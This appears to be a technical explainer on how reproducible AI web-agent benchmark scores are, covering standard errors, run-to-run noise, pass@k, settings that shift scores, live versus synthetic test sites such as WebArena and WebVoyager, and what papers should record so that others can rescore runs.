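Sometimes the range of possible scores is narrow enough to settle a comparison. Steel.dev ranks WebTactix first at 74.3%, a score that excludes 13 tasks, although a text version of the tracker wrongly gives it as 594 out of 812. On all 812 tasks, WebTactix would score between 73.2% and 74.8%. Even the lower figure is above second-placed OpAgent's 71.6%, so the missing tasks don't change the order.

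## How much can a score move when the websites and tasks stay the same?

If an agent repeats all 812 WebArena tasks on identical sites, its score will usually land within a point or two of the first result. Changing its prompt, step limit or underlying model can move the score by ten points or more. A group that sees a two-point drop after moving its sites to a new server therefore can't attribute the drop to the server until it has ruled out chance and checked that the agent's settings are the same.

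### The standard error of a score

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of what users might ask for on its sites, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference.

Count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. If the agent passes a share *p* of the tasks, the variance of a single result is *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *N* independent results has a variance *N* times smaller, and the standard error is its square root:

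**Standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)**

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 36.2% of WebArena's tasks, plus or minus 1.7 points. The 1.7 is one standard error, since √(0.362 × 0.638 / 812) = 0.0169, where 812 is the number of tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 32.9% to 39.5%, so readers who take "± 1.7" for the full margin of error will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

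The gap between two agents' scores is less certain than either score, because chance affects both. If their pass rates are similar, the gap has to be at least about 2.8 times the standard error of one score to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The figures in the table are for pass rates near 50%, where the standard error is largest.

| Tasks | Number | Standard error | Gap needed |
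|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena's multi-site tasks | 48 | 7.2 points | 20 points |
| WebArena-Lite | 165 | 3.9 points | 10.8 points |
| WebArena Verified Hard, as released | 258 | 3.1 points | 8.6 points |
| Full WebArena | 812 | 1.8 points | 4.9 points |

For agents that pass 74% of the full benchmark, the required gap is still 4.3 points. NorthCUA-Pro's 2.3-point lead on WebArena Verified is about half that.

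The gap between two scores can be too large to attribute to chance even when their 95% intervals overlap. Feng and colleagues tested one agent with recordings of people using the sites, then with those recordings plus a structured description of the sites. Its score rose from 23.3% (95% interval 20.5–26.3%) to 28.2% (25.2–31.4%). The intervals overlap by about one percentage point, but the 4.9-point gap is 2.3 times its standard error.

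### Comparing two agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, comparing their results task by task can give a more precise estimate of the difference between them than comparing their overall scores. Suppose agent A passes 568 of the 812 tasks and agent B passes 544, a lead of three percentage points. If the two scores are treated as independent, that lead is only 1.3 standard errors.

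When agents A and B attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one passed and the other failed help show which agent is better. If A alone passed *b* tasks and B alone passed *c*, A's lead is *b* − *c* tasks, with a standard error of roughly √(*b* + *c*) tasks.

| | Only A passed | Only B passed | A's lead | Standard error | Lead ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few disagreements | 72 | 48 | 24 tasks | 11.0 tasks | 2.2 |
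| Many disagreements | 162 | 138 | 24 tasks | 17.3 tasks | 1.4 |

The same lead stands out in the first case but not in the second. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell which case applies, so this comparison requires each agent's result on every task.

### Tasks from the same template

Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but WebArena's tasks come from 241 templates, and tasks from the same template are not independent. An agent that can't find the shop's best-seller report, for example, will probably fail every task that requires it.

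In the extreme case, if all the tasks from a template passed or failed together, there would be only 241 independent results, and the standard error of Claude's 36.2% would be about 3.1 points instead of 1.7. The true standard error is somewhere in between.

A common approximation is to multiply the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of tasks per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a template. With *m* = 3.4 and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.2 times as large and the standard error becomes 2.5 points.

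A group with its own task results can calculate the standard error without guessing the correlation. It can subtract the overall pass rate from each result, add up the differences within each template, square each sum, and add the squares. Taking the square root of that total and then dividing by 812 gives the standard error.

Templates affect task-by-task comparisons too. If A's 24-task lead comes from seven templates, it may reflect a few skills that B lacks, and another set of templates could easily favour B.

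Evaluators can avoid some of this by calculating a pass rate for each template and averaging the 241 rates. Suppose an agent passes all five tasks from one template and fails the only task from another. Its ordinary score is 83%, but its template average is 50%. The template average better measures how many kinds of task the agent can do, because a template with many versions no longer counts for more. It differs from the usual WebArena score, so the two don't belong in the same ranking.

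### What happens when researchers repeat a run

The standard error estimates how much an agent's score would vary across different sets of similar tasks, not across repeated runs on the same tasks. An agent that passed the same 294 tasks every time would always score 36.2%, but its standard error would still be 1.7 points.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran a GPT-5-mini agent three times on all 812 tasks. It scored 54.8% on average. It passed 43.3% of the tasks in all three runs, failed 34.6% in all three, and had mixed results on the other 22.1%.

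These figures are enough to estimate the noise between runs. On a task with mixed results, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so two runs disagree on average on about 14.7% of the tasks, or 120. The average variance of a single result is half of that share, or 0.0737, so the standard deviation of the score from run to run is √(0.0737 / 812), or about one point. That is little more than half the 1.7-point standard error that the formula gives at this pass rate.

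Scores on individual sites vary more because each site has fewer tasks. The agent's best and worst runs on GitLab were 4.4 points apart, or eight tasks out of 180. On the forum, the gap was 3.8 points after three runs and 7.6 after Ye and colleagues added three more. Adding runs can widen this gap but not narrow it, so it shouldn't be compared between studies with different numbers of runs.

Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found a wider spread with GPT-5.4-mini in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026). Their plain agent scored 38.7%, 35.8% and 29.2% in three runs on the forum. Another agent, which writes reusable functions for itself, scored 26.4%, 30.2% and 30.2%. The plain agent did better on average, but a group that ran each agent once could have found the opposite.

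Three runs can also make an agent look more stable than it is. In another of their set-ups, an agent scored exactly 57.14% on the shop admin tasks three times in a row, but its score could still vary in further runs.

The forum runs used a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at 0 it should always choose the likeliest one. But small rounding differences from the hardware and from how a server groups requests can change which word is likeliest.

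Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) show in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* how such a difference can determine whether an agent solves a task. They ran coding agents on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. In one example at temperature 0, two runs produced identical text for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in one file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the problem.

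In ten runs of each of 12 set-ups, the best and worst scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably reduce this difference.

Other studies suggest that the noise depends heavily on the agent and the tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a strong computer-use agent attempted 50 tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 of them every time and never fully solved six, so only two had mixed results. *PersonaTrail* (2026) reports standard deviations of at most 1.4 points over three runs on live websites. But scores on a single task can still vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored between 0 and 0.679 on the same task in three runs, although the site started from an identical state each time.

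### Luck that affects a whole run

The calculations so far treat luck on one task as independent of luck on the next. This assumption fails when a server fault lasts ten minutes or an agent learns during the test.

Ye and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, a method that lets an agent write lessons after each task and consult them later. If an early task goes badly, the agent may save a poor lesson and repeat the mistake. In one example, the map loaded slowly, and the agent estimated a distance with a formula instead of using the route planner. The estimate happened to pass, so the agent saved the shortcut and reused it on later tasks.

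ReasoningBank raised the average score by 1.5 points over three runs, but a gain that size could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Over six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and still not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Someone who saw only one run of each agent might have reported an improvement, no change or a loss.

Task order mattered more than the method. In two shuffled orders, the agent with ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and 50.7%, four to five points below the agent without it. Ye and colleagues point out that WebArena's default order starts with easier tasks, which gives the agent good early lessons. But they compare the shuffled runs with an agent that took the tasks in the default order, so some of the loss could come from changes that earlier tasks left on the sites.

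### How many runs are enough?

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, each agent needs nine runs to detect a two-point improvement reliably and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. The required number grows with the square of the standard deviation, so with the one-point standard deviation estimated above for WebArena, about four runs would be enough for a two-point difference and 16 for a one-point difference.

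Running each of two agents 16 times is affordable with small models. A full WebArena run with GPT-5-mini cost Ye and colleagues about $25, so all 32 runs would cost about $800.

More runs make a score on WebArena's 812 tasks more precise. A one-point lead that persists over a hundred runs is real for those tasks, but it may still disappear on a different set of tasks from the same sites.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

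Repeated attempts raised Surfer 2's WebArena score from 69.6% (pass@1) to 84.9% (pass@10). The 15.3-point gap represents about 124 tasks that the agent could do but didn't do reliably.

Surfer 2 failed about 123 tasks in all ten attempts. If every task had the same 69.6% chance of success, the chance of failing a given task ten times in a row would be less than one in 100,000. The failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, which Surfer 2 may be unable to do or which may be broken.

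With *m* attempts at each task, researchers can estimate pass@k for any *k* up to *m*. If the agent passed *c* of the *m* attempts, the chance that a random choice of *k* attempts contains at least one pass is

**1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)**

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *m*. Pass@k is the average of this over all the tasks. For an agent that passed four of ten attempts at a task, the formula gives 0.40 for one attempt and 0.83 for three.

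Pass@10 is useful to developers because it shows which tasks an agent can complete at least some of the time. It is less useful to someone who wants an agent to place an order, because it relies on an evaluator that has the right answer to identify the successful attempt. An ordinary user has no such evaluator, and ten attempts might leave them with several orders.

That user may care more about consistency. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes between success on a single attempt, success with retries and success on every attempt, which is often written pass^k. Ye and colleagues' agent averaged 54.8%, but its pass@3 was 65.4% and its pass^3 was 43.3%, a difference of 22 points.

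Surfer 2's published scores are compatible with almost any level of consistency. If 69.6% is the average of the same ten attempts, the share of tasks it passed in all ten could be anywhere from zero to 68%.

### Settings that change the score

The changes in the table below all had effects too large to be ordinary noise, except perhaps the one on GitLab.

| What changed | Where | Score |
|---|---|---|
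| Step limit raised from 10 to 15 (Hajimiri and colleagues) | Shop admin panel | 48.7% to 57.1% |
| The same change (Hajimiri and colleagues) | GitLab | 27.2% to 30.6% |
| Recordings of people using the sites (Feng and colleagues) | WebArena Verified | 14.2% to 23.3% |
| Recordings and site descriptions (Feng and colleagues) | WebArena Verified | 14.2% to 28.2% |
| Temperature raised from 0 to 1, with the model DeepSWE (Bjarnason and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified | 20.4% to 31.4% |

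**Step limits.** Across the four sites that Hajimiri and colleagues tested, five extra steps raised the score from 41.4% to 45.4%. On the forum, the benefit levelled off at around 25 steps. Published limits differ by far more than five steps. The original WebArena agents had 30 steps, while OpenAI allowed its Computer-Using Agent 200. Surfer 2's planner could take 20 steps and its browsing component 50. If the limit of 50 applies to each subtask, the agent could in principle take close to a thousand steps. A high limit helps agents that recover slowly from mistakes but does little for those that give up early.

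**Knowledge of the sites.** Recordings of people doing WebArena's own tasks helped Feng and colleagues' agent most on the forum, where its score rose from 13.2% to 58.5%. Some of the gain could come from copying the recordings. The agent also improved on tasks without a recording, from 12.6% to 23.1%, which Feng and colleagues take as evidence that it generalised. But the human study covered 170 of the 241 task templates, so many of these tasks are probably close variants of recorded ones, which weakens that evidence.

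OpenAI supplied similar knowledge as written tips for each site. Its forum prompt gives the URL format for listing a user's posts and comments, which is what an agent needs for the Worcester task. The GitLab tips include a note that "main" often means the branch called "master", and the admin tips include instructions for adding a new size or colour to a product.

OpenAI also told its agent to keep answers as short as possible, to write distances as "5km" without a space, and to answer 0 instead of "N/A" when a count is zero. OpenAI didn't publish a score without the tips and these rules, so it's unclear how much of the 58.1% depends on them.

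Even small changes in wording may affect scores. Andreux and colleagues write that such changes caused swings of 5–10% in Surfer 2's accuracy, but they give no table of results to support this. Hajimiri and colleagues had to add an instruction for GPT-5.4-mini because it kept asking the user questions when no user was there to reply. They gave the instruction to all the agents that used this model, which kept the comparison fair.

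**Browsers.** OpenAI ran WebArena in Operator's own browser because its model navigates by clicking the visible address bar and back button. The usual Playwright set-up provides those functions as commands. Surfer 2 used Chrome controlled by Selenium. Neither developer reports a score with a second browser, so the browser's effect on the score is unknown.

### When the model changes

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 31.4% on WebArena, compared with 23.5% in an earlier test by Boisvert and colleagues. The 7.9-point gap is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups used very similar agents but different versions of GPT-4o.

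Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues suggest that the newer version may reason better because of additional training, or that its training data may have included parts of WebArena, which is publicly available. Testing both versions on new, unpublished tasks from the same sites would help to distinguish these explanations. If the newer version had only memorised WebArena, it would do no better than the old one on the unpublished tasks.

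Part of the increase may also come from a change to the agent. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues gave theirs a record of all its previous reasoning during a task, which the earlier agent didn't have. They don't report GPT-4o's score without this record.

In this case, the model versions at least had different dates in their names. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, a group that repeats its test six months later may get a different score and wrongly suspect that its servers caused the change.

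AgentLab includes a tool that can help find the cause by repeating the exact actions from an old run and showing any differences between the old and new prompts. If the pages still match but the model now chooses different actions, the sites are probably not the cause. Because models vary between runs, the group should check many tasks before concluding that the model has changed. The group could also rerun an open-weight model whose files it has kept. If that model's score also dropped, the likely cause would be the sites or the harness.

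### Which restarts count as a new attempt?

Web-agent runs often stop for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a crashed browser or an overloaded model server. Restarting these runs is reasonable, but some restarts give the agent a second chance at a task it failed.

| What happens | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The browser crashes, and the harness restarts the task on a reset site | One attempt |
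| The model's output isn't a valid action, and the harness asks again | One attempt, because this is part of the harness |
| The agent's own checker rejects its answer, and the agent continues | One attempt, if the checker can't see the reference answer or the verdict |
| The agent makes several full runs and chooses one answer itself | One submitted answer, reported with the number of runs behind it |
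| The group reruns the tasks that the evaluator failed and keeps any new passes | Pass@2, even if the group calls it pass@1 |

BrowserGym's standard agent gets four tries at producing a valid action before the task counts as a failure. Surfer 2 has a checker of the third kind, which examines the agent's recent screenshots and actions before it accepts an answer. Both features can raise a score legitimately, because a user would benefit from them too.

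Rerunning only the failed tasks can raise a score substantially. The pass@2 of Ye and colleagues' agent, calculated from their results, is about 62%. A group that reran each failed task once without disclosing it would report a score about seven points above the agent's true average of 54.8%.

Restarts are harder to justify when the agent may have caused the fault. If a site freezes by itself, the group should restart the task. But if the agent crashes the browser by opening an enormous report, an automatic restart gives it another chance to avoid its own mistake. A time-out is hard to classify because either a slow site or a slow agent could be responsible.

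Hajimiri and colleagues reran a task immediately when they identified a network problem or browser crash. If they had waited, agents that learn during the test would have done the tasks in between without any lessons from the interrupted one.

A fair rule for restarting runs depends on the type of fault, not on whether the run passed. If a group looks for crashes only among failed runs, restarts can raise the score but never lower it. The group should decide in advance which error messages trigger a restart and apply that rule to both passed and failed runs, for every agent in the comparison.

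## Are benchmarks on live or synthetic websites easier to repeat?

Synthetic websites make a test easier to repeat, because a research group can restore all pages and records exactly. Live websites change between runs, block some agents and show different pages in different countries. But synthetic websites remove only some of the variation, and developers publish very little about how much scores on the newer synthetic benchmarks vary from run to run.

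| What could change between two runs | Self-hosted copies of real software | Live websites | Purpose-built synthetic sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and layout | No, if the group keeps the same images | Yes, at any time | No, if the group keeps the same files |
| Starting state | Only if a reset fails or misses something | Yes | Only if a reset fails or misses something |
| Access to the sites | Only through faults in the group's own set-up | Yes, through CAPTCHAs, blocks and outages | Only through faults in the group's own set-up |
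| Correct answers | Rarely, mainly where they depend on the date | Yes | Rarely |
| Model, harness and judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Live websites: the case of WebVoyager

WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking.com and GitHub. Research groups can use it without installing any websites, but they can't reset the sites between runs.

For *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two annotators independently examine every task. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel search in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024, which no agent can now complete as written. Many groups move such dates into the future. How far they move them affects the difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar one month at a time. Agent-E's developers added eight months, but many other groups don't explain what they did.

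Other tasks depend on when and where the agent runs. One is to find locksmiths that are "open now". The sports site ESPN may hide ice hockey from its home page in some countries, and visitors from the European Union often have to dismiss a cookie banner first. Only three of the 11 WebVoyager results that Akkil and colleagues compare come with a location.

Sites also block agents. WebVoyager's developers tried to avoid sites with CAPTCHAs, but Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now show them to visitors they suspect of being bots. To avoid this, Andreux and colleagues sent Surfer 2's traffic through a changing set of proxies, so it appeared to come from different addresses. They also used Bing for tasks that had depended on Google. Both workarounds are sensible, but searching Bing is a different test from searching Google, and proxies in different countries could bring up different versions of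 a site.

These problems have become common. In the experiments for *WebHarbor* (2026), a set of offline copies of real sites, 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were outdated. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, another live benchmark.

Scores on live websites can still be stable over short periods, as the repeated runs in *PersonaTrail* showed. The bigger difficulty is comparing a new score with one from a year ago.

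### Each group removes different tasks

As tasks expire, each group decides for itself which ones to drop. In the table below, the figures for Operator come from OpenAI, those for Surfer 2 from Andreux and colleagues, and the rest from Akkil and colleagues. The last column shows the score each agent would get on all 643 tasks if it failed every task its developers removed.

| Agent | Tasks removed | Reported score | Lowest possible score on all 643 |
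|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E (first version) | 0 | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Convergence's Proxy | 3 | 82% | 81.6% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 8 | 85.8% | 84.7% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 35 | 87% | 82.3% |
| Surfer 2 | 53 | 97.1% | 89.1% |
| Browser Use | 55 | 89% | 81.4% |

Browser Use ranks second by reported score but second to last in the final column. It removed 55 tasks as "impossible", but Akkil and colleagues write that many of them were merely difficult. Some were impossible, so Browser Use's true rank is probably somewhere between the two.

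The number of removed tasks may not show how much a group changed a benchmark, because the group can also rewrite tasks. Skyvern removed only eight tasks, but it changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to a request for one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

OpenAI warned that its result might not be directly comparable with earlier ones, because other groups had tested at different times and removed different tasks. Andreux and colleagues reduced this problem by using the 590 tasks that Magnitude, the developer of a rival agent, had already selected. Their comparison with Magnitude's score of 93.9% is therefore fairer than their comparisons with the other agents in the table.

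Scoring methods also vary. Agent-E's developers judged every run by hand. Browser Use's developers used an automatic evaluator and then reviewed only the runs it marked as failed or unknown, so their corrections could only raise the score.

Andreux and colleagues judged each attempt by the majority verdict of three GPT-4o calls. They report that Surfer 2 passed each of the 590 tasks at least once in ten attempts, but repeated attempts give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly passed 5% of failed attempts, independently each time, a task that the agent always failed would have a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten attempts.

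### Emergence WebVoyager's rules

Akkil and colleagues revised WebVoyager to make results from different groups more comparable. Their version has 535 tasks: 45 for search engines and 35 for each of the other 14 sites. They removed tasks that hardly need a browser, such as finding the men's 100-metre world record, and added harder ones. Their rules for writing tasks are:

- **Website:** Each task names the site the agent must use. An agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails.
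- **Wording:** The instruction asks for what the evaluator will check. For example, "book a hotel" becomes "find a hotel" if the agent doesn't have to make a reservation.
- **Dates:** A script fills in the dates just before the test. The Bali task always asks for a stay that starts 20 days later and lasts four nights.
- **Time of day:** A fixed time replaces "now", so the locksmiths must be open at 10 a.m.
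- **Success:** Written criteria list the acceptable answers and any steps the agent must take.

The rules also limit human help to CAPTCHAs on sites the task requires. The group may retry a task only if the failure clearly came from outside the agent, for instance from a rate limit or an outage. It may not retry after a mistake by the agent, even one caused by a bug in the agent's software. Akkil and colleagues also recommend using a US IP address and recording a video of every run.

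These rules remove much of the freedom that groups had, but the sites themselves still change. A hotel search for 20 days ahead takes about the same number of clicks all year, but in early December it shows Christmas prices and sold-out rooms.

Annotators using the new criteria agreed 95.9% of the time, which would mean about 22 disagreements over 535 runs. This is good evidence that two people will judge the same recording the same way. It doesn't show whether a second run would get the same score, and Akkil and colleagues don't report a second run.

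### Why did Operator score 68.6% instead of 87%?

Akkil and colleagues tested Operator on their new version of WebVoyager, and it passed 68.6% of the tasks. OpenAI had reported 87% on the original in January 2025. The 18.4-point gap is more than seven times its standard error, so it is too large to be due to chance.

Akkil and colleagues don't say when they ran the test. Their example of a filled-in Bali task starts on 20 May 2025, which suggests they ran the script around the end of April, three months after OpenAI published its score. No site accounts for more than 8.4% of the tasks, so a change to one website couldn't have caused the whole drop. Even a perfect score on Booking.com, where Operator passed only 35% of tasks, would have raised the total by just over four points. Changes to several sites, or to Operator itself, could have had a larger effect.

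Akkil and colleagues considered about 15% of the original tasks too easy, and about 10% of the new set needs deeper reasoning or more complicated navigation. Even if Operator had passed every easy task and failed every harder one, this change would have lowered its score only from 87% to about 76%, leaving more than seven points of the drop unexplained. The rule about staying on the named website may account for some of the rest, but Akkil and colleagues don't report how many runs failed because of it.

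OpenAI scored its runs with GPT-4o, while Akkil and colleagues used human judges. Akkil's team cites earlier research in which automatic evaluators disagreed with people on 20–40% of WebVoyager runs. Scoring alone would explain the gap between the two results if GPT-4o wrongly passed about a fifth of the runs it accepted and never wrongly failed one, but it would explain none of the gap if wrong passes and wrong failures were equally common.

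Of the three, only scoring could plausibly account for the whole gap by itself, but a third result suggests that it wasn't the only cause. *WebHarbor* lists a WebVoyager score of 70.9% for the preview version of OpenAI's computer-use model, taken from the developers of the OpenWebRL agent. That is close to 68.6%, even though it comes from the ordinary WebVoyager and not the harder version. However, the preview model may have differed from Operator, and the other settings probably differed too.

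Most of the team works at Emergence AI, which also develops Agent-E, a competitor of Operator. This is a reason to want an independent check, which the published rules and criteria make easier.

If Akkil and colleagues kept their recordings of Operator, they could easily test how much the judge affected the score by giving the same runs to a GPT-4o judge with the original WebVoyager prompt. A score near 87% would mean that most of the gap came from the judge.

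### Four newer controlled benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2026 avoid live websites but cover more sites or tasks than WebArena.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Websites | Starting point for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Pro | 300 | 20 | A new container with its data already inside |
| WebForge | 934 | A small site for each task | A fixed set of web pages |
| WebHarbor | 3,518, of which 306 form the test set | 153 | A restored database |
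| WebStep | 1,800 | 10 | Data generated from the task's random seed |

**WebArena-Pro** is the closest to WebArena. Nine of its applications are adapted open-source programs, such as the file-storage service Nextcloud, and the other 11 are custom sites built with AI assistance. Before each task, the harness starts a new container, waits for the site to respond, logs in and opens the first page, whereas WebArena's official procedure resets the sites only after a full run. Starting a new container for each task is practical partly because 18 of the 20 compressed images are smaller than 2 GB.

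Each task has several criteria, and the agent must meet all of them. Simple checks of the site's data or the agent's answer settle the clearest criteria. The rest go through a series of graders ending with a language model, and if one grader marks a criterion as failed, the next grades it again. A later grader can overturn a failure but never a pass, so this method probably produces more false positives than false negatives.

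The judge is Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, so other groups can keep using the same version. In a test on 300 runs, it agreed with people on 89.5% of the criteria. *WebArena-Pro* reports no results from repeated runs, though it says they would strengthen its conclusions. Repeating the runs would have been affordable, since a full run of the coding agent Codex cost $166 in model fees.

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to generate both the tasks and the websites. One agent plans a task, a second builds the site, and a third fixes faults and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. A fourth agent then follows the planned solution in a real browser. This check removed 326 of the 1,260 generated tasks.

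In one example, the user wants to book a wedding venue. The agent has to compare a price calendar with a chart of when the roses bloom, choose a Saturday that suits both, and report the confirmation code and total cost. The code appears only after the agent books the venue, so the evaluator can check most of the work from the final answer.

WebForge sites need no server, so a group can run one by opening a file. They keep carts and forms in the browser's storage, so a new browser profile should reset the site. But the group needs the published files, because running the generator again would produce different tasks. Yuan and colleagues report one score per model at each difficulty level, but not how much it varies between runs. Of the 934 tasks, 827 were solved by at least one of the 14 model configurations. The other 107 may simply be hard, or some may have faults that the fourth agent missed.

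**WebHarbor** imitates real sites such as Amazon and Booking.com. Coding agents build the copies, and volunteers compare them with the originals and try out the tasks. Each copy keeps its data in SQLite, a small database stored in a single file, so resetting it doesn't require restarting a large application. Aiming Lab's *WebHarbor*, the project's earlier web page, advertises resets in milliseconds. The later paper measured an average of 6.7 seconds, which includes moving data and managing the test machines.

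Two graders, a script and a language model, agreed on 87% to 99.6% of the runs in the test set. These figures overstate how reliable the graders are in general, because the developers had kept only tasks on which the two usually agreed. The score still depends on the grader. With the same harness, GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% of the tasks when graded by the scripts and 95.4% when graded by the language model.

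*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduced **WebStep**, which generates each task's data from a random seed, a number that makes a random-number generator produce the same sequence every time. The same seed therefore gives every group the same products, messages and user profiles, with exactly one item that satisfies the instruction.

WebStep's sites also respond the same way whenever an agent takes the same action in the same state. The benchmark records each state, which makes it easier to find out why two runs had different results. Researchers can look for the last state the runs shared and see what the agent did differently next.

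Of the four groups of developers, only Chung and colleagues mention repeated scores. They report "low variance across repeated runs" for OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents but give no figures.

### What each design gives up

Self-hosted copies of real software behave like real applications because they run the same code, but they take a lot of work to prepare and cover few sites. WebArena has no flight search or music player. WebArena-Pro adds both, but as custom-built imitations.

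Live websites have the most realistic pages, including awkward date pickers, endless scrolling and content embedded from other sites, but the tasks set on them are often less realistic. Researchers can't let an agent buy hundreds of products on Amazon, so most tasks in live benchmarks involve finding information. In WebHarbor, by contrast, 36% of the tasks change something stored on the site and 32% need a login.

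Purpose-built sites leave out much of what makes the web difficult. A WebForge shop has tens or hundreds of products instead of millions, and can't show prices that change by the second. WebHarbor replaces some interactive maps with static versions. WebStep has no personalised recommendations or content that loads late, and its instructions follow templates.

It is unclear how much this changes the conclusions. *WebHarbor* tested four agents on the live WebVoyager sites and on its copies of them:

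| Agent | Live sites | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% |

The four agents rank in the same order on the live sites and the copies, which is encouraging, although two random rankings of four agents would match about 4% of the time. The gaps between the agents are very different. GPT-5.1 was 18.2 points behind Orchard-4B on the live sites but only 3.8 behind on the copies. The WebHarbor team attributes the higher scores on the copies to the absence of blocks and outdated content. The copies may also be easier because they contain fewer pages and products.

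WebChoreArena (Miyai et al.) includes a comparison of agents using 70 tasks on real websites. With so few tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the comparison can detect only large differences between agents.

Every design also needs upkeep. Live tasks expire, and synthetic sites need careful checking at the start. In a pilot study of 26 WebHarbor sites, reviewers found broken or shallow interactions in 14. Each site needs two or three rounds of review lasting one to two hours each, so reviewing all 153 would take about 300 to 900 hours. The copies stay the same while the real sites change, so a score can remain repeatable but gradually become less relevant to the current web.

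A group that needs live websites can still compare two agents fairly by giving both the same task within minutes of each other, from the same country and with the same judge. Most changes to a site would then affect both agents.

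## What must a paper record so that others can check its score?

To check a score, outsiders need a record of what the agent did on each task and a description of how the group ran the test. They can use the record to score the same runs again, which takes little effort and exposes faulty evaluators. The description lets them repeat the test or work out why their own result differs.

### Scoring a finished run without the websites

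Many of WebArena's original evaluators, including the one for the car question, read the website itself, so they have to run before anyone resets it.

WebArena Verified scores each run from only two files, so anyone can do the scoring months later on a laptop. One file contains the agent's answer in a fixed format. The other is a network trace, saved as a HAR file, which logs the requests the browser sent and the replies it received.

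ServiceNow uses task 108 as its example, which asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The run and its scoring go as follows:

1. The agent looks up the orders in the shop's admin panel while the harness records the traffic. For each request, the trace gives the address, the type of request and the server's status code, such as 200 for success.
2. The agent fills in its answer. It gives the task type as "retrieve" and the status as "success", and reports 12 orders for "Jan", 7 for "Feb", 5 for "March", 9 for "April" and 5 for "May".
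3. The evaluator converts the answer to a standard form, so "Jan" becomes "january" and 12 becomes 12.0.
4. It compares the task type, the status and the monthly figures with the reference answer. They all match, so the run scores 1.
5. It saves the original answer, the converted answer and the reference answer in a result file, together with the task's revision number, the software version and two checksums.

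A paper should record two checksums, one for the evaluator's code and one for the task data. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change, so two groups with matching checksums used the same test. Version numbers are less reliable. ServiceNow's sample result gives the version as 2.0.0, but the package page for *WebArena Verified* lists 1.2.3.

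The sample result for task 108 lists only one evaluator, which checks the answer, so an agent that found the five numbers in someone else's published results would presumably pass too. The trace matters more in task 44, where the agent must open its to-do list on GitLab, because a second evaluator searches the trace for a visit to the right page.

For tasks that change a site, the benchmark verifies "backend state" (the data stored on the server), according to the abstract of *WebArena Verified*. An evaluator that runs without the website can't read that data, so it has to infer the result from the recorded requests and responses. These are usually good evidence, since a post that the server accepted is very probably on the forum. But if the agent later deletes the post, the evaluator also has to account for the deletion request.

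### What rescoring can and can't correct

Rescoring can correct faults in the evaluator. If someone discovers that the shop had eight successful orders in February, every group can rescore its saved runs on task 108 without paying to run the model again.

Rescoring can't correct a run in which the website was already wrong. In the earlier forum example, a misplaced car question makes the agent count the wrong account's comments in task 28. If the agent answers 4, the saved file will still contain 4 when it is rescored. Rescoring also can't correct a run in which the map was broken, because nobody knows what the agent would have done with a working one.

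The trace may at least show that something went wrong. HAR files record how long each reply took and can store the text of each page, which would show the misplaced post. A group can search its traces for server errors and slow pages, then rerun the affected tasks on repaired sites.

A browser's trace doesn't cover an agent's other tools. When Feng and colleagues gave their agent descriptions of the sites, it made 4,066 calls to tools that do more than read or search files, including a command line and web search. Requests sent from a command line normally bypass the browser, so its trace doesn't record them. The evaluator could therefore fail a correct run if one of these requests made the required change to the site, and a reader of the trace couldn't tell whether another had fetched an answer from the open internet. Groups that provide such tools should also publish logs of the calls to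 them.

A trace doesn't prove that a run is genuine either, because it is a text file that anyone can edit.

Groups also need to record which copies of the sites they used. ServiceNow released its smaller site images in February 2026 and fixed several known problems in the sites, so WebArena Verified scores from January and March may come from different versions of the sites. ServiceNow's start commands don't specify an image version, so Docker looks for the one labelled "latest", and the image with that label can change. Publishing each image's digest, a checksum that identifies its exact contents, solves this problem.

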